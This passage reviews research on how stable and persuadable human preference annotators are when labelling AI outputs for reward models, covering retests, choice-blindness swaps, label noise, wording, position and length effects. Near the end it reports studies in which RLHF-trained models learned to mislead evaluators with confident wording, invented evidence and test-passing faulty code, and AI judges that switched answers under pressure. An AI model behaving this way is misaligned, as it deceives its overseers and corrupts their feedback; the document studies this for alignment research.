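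The instability could arise because a person knows exactly what they asked but has no settled view on how much an assistant should use personal details. Their needs may also have changed in three days, especially if they no longer had the problem that prompted the question.

The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, because people were more likely to give the same answer again when their preference was strong. This is a sensible way to reduce random error, but it would not remove the influence of a persuasive reply that made someone feel strongly while reading it.

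### Consistent annotators who disagree with each other

Developers more often measure agreement between annotators, since several people usually judge each item anyway. But the level of agreement, whether high or low, doesn't reliably show how stable the annotators' opinions are.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose output A and 40% choose output B. Two annotators picked at random will agree about 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. This is true whether 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or everyone chooses afresh each time with a 60% chance of picking A. Agreement between annotators therefore cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part. Repeated ratings can, because if the same people judge the pair again, all of them will repeat their choice in the first case and only about 52% will in the second.

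In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how similar AI replies seem to people. Eight annotators rated pairs of replies from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the replies in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. The annotators rated overall similarity in one round, then similarity of meaning and of form in another. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

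| What they rated | Same person gave exactly the same score again | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |

Every repeated score was within one point of the original. When rating meaning, people were most consistent with their own earlier scores but agreed least with each other. They evidently had different standards but applied them consistently.

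These judgments were much more consistent than the choices between personal-assistant replies, but the tasks differed. The repeats came later in the same round, so some annotators may have remembered their first score. Qiu and colleagues also gave annotators written definitions and worked examples, and told them not to consider which reply was better. Annotators who describe two texts consistently therefore may not choose between them as consistently.

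Annotators can also agree closely when the differences in quality are obvious. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small single-author study, nine people scored 300 replies from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Many of the questions were about facts or mathematics, where people can check the answers. Annotators might agree less closely about two fluent pieces of advice. Nobody scored the replies a second time, so the study did not measure whether annotators would repeat their own scores.

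Tiwari also tested two AI models as judges, having each score every reply three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average, so a judge's repeatability does not guarantee that its standard is good.

Pooling many judgments also hides individual instability. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people react to advertising in AI replies, reports a reliability of 0.97 to 0.98 between preferences estimated from two random halves of the labels. Averages can be this steady even if individual choices are not. For instance, if 1,000 people each had a 65% chance of choosing the same output, only 54.5% would be expected to repeat their choice if asked again. Yet the share choosing that output would usually differ by less than 6 points between two random halves of the group. The average would be just as steady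 if a misleading feature of the output had led people to favor it.

Some of the disagreement between annotators reflects lasting differences. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted a person's harm ratings better when they took account of that individual, which would be difficult if everyone's ratings were random. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores. But the personal characteristics Li and colleagues measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they allowed for combinations of characteristics. Without repeated ratings, they could not tell how much of the rest came from stable personal standards and how much would change on another day.

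### The cost of a better retest

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers could obtain this evidence cheaply. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and always with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels could add 500 repeats for $250. A more thorough design would also reword 10% to 15% of the items. For important datasets, they suggest having the same annotators judge 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks.

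The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too low to assess individuals with much confidence. Someone who repeats 68% of their choices in the long run could easily score from about 48% to 88% on 20 items, so the test would often fail to distinguish them from someone tossing a coin. The combined results would be far more precise. With 500 repeats, the group's overall rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with more than 10 in the three-day retest.

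## Experiments that try to change annotators' judgments

To find out what can change annotators' labels, and in which direction, researchers have to vary something other than the quality of the output and see how the judgments change. For example, they can alter the record of an annotator's choice, the instructions, or the style of a reply.

### Replacing the chosen reply with the rejected one

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has replaced their recorded choice with the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether this happens in annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI replies from a public preference dataset. Half of the comparisons were followed by a new page that showed the chosen reply on its own, with a request to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected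 reply, under a heading that labeled it the person's choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star came from the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

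That person had clearly taken on the substituted reply, but most people had not. Wu sorted the explanations by the text they referred to.

| Explanation given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

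Of the 111 explanations that were specific and raised no objection, 62% matched the original choice. Participants may have written these from memory without rereading the page, which would mean they missed the swap and kept their opinion. The exact split is uncertain because AI models did most of the sorting and a second round of checks moved 13 explanations out of the group that described the substituted reply.

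The experiment provides little evidence about persuasion. In ordinary annotation, the software records a choice when the annotator makes it, so a later swap doesn't affect the label unless the record is wrong. Wu's participants would have been poor at catching such an error, but a persuader has to change the choice. Wu did not ask people to choose again after a swap, so could not measure whether anyone had changed their mind. The page also did not show the replies side by side, whereas professional platforms often keep both on the screen.

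Many of the choices were probably close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. Even without being tricked, people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a third of their choices three days later. Someone who could easily have chosen either reply has little reason to object when given the other one.

### Swapped faces, photographs and political opinions

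In the original choice-blindness experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time and 30% by the end of the experiment.

If settled opinions protect people from such tricks, people should notice more often when someone reverses their answers about morals or politics. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email appeared to want it permitted. The experimenters asked people to read these answers aloud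 and explain them. People noticed 41% of the reversals immediately and 47% in all.

Experiments on political opinions have given less consistent results. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' answers on issues that divided the two main camps, and the voters detected at most 22% of the changes. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another.

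| What people had judged | Swaps noticed or corrected |
|---|---|
| AI replies | 9% |
| Faces | 13% at the time |
| Moral statements | 41% at the time |
| Political issues, Sweden | At most 22% |
| Political issues, United States | 12% and 41% |

The two American figures differ slightly more than the figures for faces and moral statements do, possibly because of the method. The lower figure came from a paper survey altered by sleight of hand. People may have concluded that the answers were their own because writing on paper doesn't seem able to change by itself. The higher figure came from a computer version, where people may have been quicker to suspect an error. Comparisons across studies are therefore a poor guide to how much settled opinions protect people.

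Comparisons within one study are better evidence. Hall and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating had been more extreme. This could be partly because reversing an extreme rating changes it more. On their nine-point scale, a 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes a 4. People still missed 31% of reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice, which fits the earlier evidence that how strongly people say they hold a view is an unreliable guide to how much it resists change.

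People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps immediately. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Counting both kinds of report, people had noticed 92% of the swaps. They seldom picked an unswapped pair, so guessing does not explain the result. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Ten people never spoke up, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

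Eight swaps are more than most such studies use, and people became more likely to speak up as the swaps continued. Only 24% reported the first one, but 76% identified it later. Photographs are also easier to tell apart than two paragraphs of similar advice, so Wu's participants probably missed more. But nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire after objecting to none of their swaps. Wu argues that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same wrong label either way. It matters a great deal for judging whether participants were persuaded, because someone who sees the error and lets it pass has kept their opinion.

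A false record of people's choices can sometimes change their later preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may like the swapped-in option better within seconds. Hall and colleagues' political experiment in Sweden shifted voting intentions, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. A swap pushes each person towards the option they rejected, so it favours a particular kind of output only if whoever controls the record decides which choices to reverse.

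### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the damage that wrong labels cause, by training reward models on data in which a known share of the labels was reversed at random. The Bradley-Terry setting gives a simple expectation. If annotators choose the better output with probability p, and a share e of the labels is then reversed, the better output's share of the labels becomes

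p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

so that p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the better output's lead over 50%, and the lead disappears only when half of them are reversed. Wu found that the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies halved at error rates on either side of 25%, with 16% of the labels wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

The small model's accuracy in picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of its training labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points at 30%. The formula predicts this, because random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Wu, however, presents it as hidden damage, since developers usually check accuracy.

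Errors are more serious when they fall on pairs with similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Annotators may also be easiest to influence on close pairs, but Wu's evidence for that comes from AI models acting as judges. The human experiment did not measure how strongly people preferred their choices.

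### Showing a number, teaching a rule and rewording a question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran experiments in which people chose between two clips of a driving game. People could judge the clips by the points collected or by the driver's decisions, and the researchers changed what happened before they chose.

In one experiment, some people saw the points for each clip on the screen, others saw a measure of how far the decisions fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Both groups that saw a figure, with about 40 people in each, moved clearly towards the rule their figure represented, although nobody told them to use it. Zaller's accessibility axiom predicts this, since the figure was in front of people as they chose. But the figures were also accurate and hard to calculate mentally, so following them was reasonable.

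Teaching people one of the rules had a similarly clear effect, with ten people in each group. The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to another game, with a spaceship and different scoring. People taught to compare points still did so, but training in judging decisions made no reliable difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the group taught to judge decisions was tired, because that rule takes more mental work, and its members did report more trouble concentrating. The control group also leaned toward judging decisions without any training, so the training would have had less effect on people who already judged that way.

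Changing only the question's wording had much less effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both alternatives moved labels slightly in the intended direction, but only the shift towards immediate outcomes was statistically significant. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither of two rewordings significantly shifted labels towards the intended rule, and one shifted them towards a different rule. With nine or ten people per group, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

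Small changes in labels may still matter after training. In the original game, reward models trained on the reworded-question data led to nearly optimal driving more often than those trained on the control data. The rewording helped because the researchers matched it to how the model would interpret the answers. Careless wording could presumably make the results worse.

Annotators may also have a view but give a label that differs from it to suit their purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed that their choices would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

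### Ten annotators and several versions of the same instructions

If constructed judgments were easy to move, any change in the instructions might disturb them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced freelancers to rate AI answers under several wordings of the same instructions. For example, annotators judged whether a reply was understandable under one wording, and whether it was clear and easy to comprehend under another. At least three annotators rated each of the 650 items.

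Agreement stayed high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 on the main measure, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Two other measures gave lower values, 0.71 and 0.63. Because no group kept a single wording throughout, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from the instructions and how much from differences between the annotators.

A high kappa can also occur alongside a consistent shift. Suppose one wording leads all annotators to approve the same 60% of the replies, and another leads them all to approve those and a further 10% of the replies. Two people with different wordings will then agree on 90% of the replies. They would agree on 54% by chance (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78. The study's result is therefore evidence against large shifts but not against a shift of about ten percentage points.

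The rewordings were also meant to leave the task unchanged, and they gave annotators no new reason to favour any reply. Someone who constructs a judgment from the reply itself would have had the same considerations to draw on under each version. But with the requests about a nuclear reactor, the wording of what annotators were judging changed.

AI judges reacted much more strongly to the same rewordings. With fixed instructions, five runs of each model agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. Across reworded instructions, Subasic and colleagues report average kappas between 0.24 and 0.40 in different parts of their analysis. Direct pressure can also change AI judges' choices. When Wu told 13 models that the reply they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched to that reply in 91% of cases. Replacing people with AI judges would not by itself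 make preference labels harder to change.

### Position and length

The clearest case of people leaning the same way when their options are identical is a well-known study from the 1970s, which Wu summarises. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. People choosing at random, like Converse's coin-tossers, would have spread their choices evenly.

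Developers can deal with position bias fairly easily by having the software place the replies in random order, as Wu's experiment and *LLMAdBench* did. A preference for the right-hand side then helps each reply about equally often, so it makes the labels noisier but does not teach a reward model to favour one kind of output.

Length is harder to neutralise because it is part of the output. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for judging quality, the output designed to be better won 66.9% of annotators' comparisons, 16.9 points above chance. On one assumption about the role of length, about 66% of that advantage, or roughly 11 points, was associated with length. Without those points, that output would have won only about 56% of the time.

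These figures do not show that annotators chose longer outputs because they were long. The better outputs were generally longer, and a more complete answer may need more words. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers would have to add words that contribute nothing and see whether the labels changed.

A reward model's preference for long replies is also not proof that its annotators preferred them. Wu reversed half the labels at random, which removed any information they carried about quality or length. The resulting model's scores still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.39, so some of this preference can arise during training.

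### Confident wording and convincing wrong answers

Two studies from 2024 come closer to testing whether the output itself can persuade annotators. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had AI models write replies that were more or less assertive, and asked paid annotators to mark the errors. They checked these marks against a more careful set of judgments and found that annotators overlooked more factual errors when the reply sounded confident. The comparison did not fully isolate tone, because a model instructed to write assertively may also change what it claims.

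In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared answers from models before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems, and evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

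The models had learned from a reward for approval, without instructions to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, some of their faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators thought to run. The models had learned to produce features that swayed many evaluators in the same direction, which is the feedback loop that worries critics of the ceiling argument.

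The evaluators had no earlier opinion about the passages or programs, and much of their information came from the model's output. Their lack of an opinion could explain the result, but so could a shortage of time. Even a programmer with firm views on good code might approve a faulty program after ten minutes, and a beginner might find the fault if given a whole day. Both studies also used models far weaker than current ones. Current models may be more convincing when they are wrong, but they are wrong less often on tasks like these.

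### Varying familiarity while keeping the text the same

The experiments differ in what the annotators brought to the task and in what the researchers could measure.

| Change | Earlier view | Right answer | Shift in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped record of the choice (Wu) | Probably none on most pairs | For some pairs | Not measured |
| Displayed figure or training (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | On the goal, not on how to compare clips | Only under a chosen rule | Yes, usually towards the rule |
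| Reworded question (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Same as above | Only under a chosen rule | Weak and inconsistent |
| Reworded instructions (Subasic and colleagues) | Not measured | For some tasks | Not measured |
| Assertive wording (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo) | Not measured | Yes | Yes, fewer errors noticed |
| Answers after RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | None on the specific item | Yes | Yes, more wrong answers approved |

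None of these experiments compared how the same persuasive text affected people with and without a settled opinion. So they leave open whether the lack of a settled opinion is what makes annotators persuadable, which is the central claim in the reply to the ceiling argument.

An experiment could test this using the regulation of holiday lets. A random half of the annotators would read the main arguments about holiday lets, discuss them and commit to a position. The other half would do the same for an unrelated subject. A week later, everyone would compare two outputs, one recommending a cap on the number of lets and the other a licence fee. For a random half of each group, the output recommending the fee would include two additional arguments. The researchers would compare how far these arguments moved each group's labels.

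Random assignment matters because people who already know a subject differ in other ways from people who do not. Another group should read the arguments without committing to a position. If that group resisted changing its judgments as much as the committed group did, the resistance would come from knowledge rather than commitment. *LLMAdBench* already uses part of this design by having people judge the same pairs of replies with and without a label that identifies advertising.

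In the earlier example about patient records, two more reasons for output B changed the novice's probability of choosing A by 12.5 points and the engineer's by about 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the two shifts, researchers would need about 1,050 independent judgments in each of the four main groups, or 4,200 in all. At the 50 cents per label in Ghafouri and colleagues' costing example, the labels would cost about $2,100, and the week-long preparation would cost far more.

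A much larger shift among the unprepared annotators than among the committed ones would support the reply to the ceiling argument. Similar shifts in both groups would undermine the reply's explanation, but would restore the ceiling only if they were also small. If the added arguments moved committed annotators by 12 points too, settled opinions would offer developers little protection.
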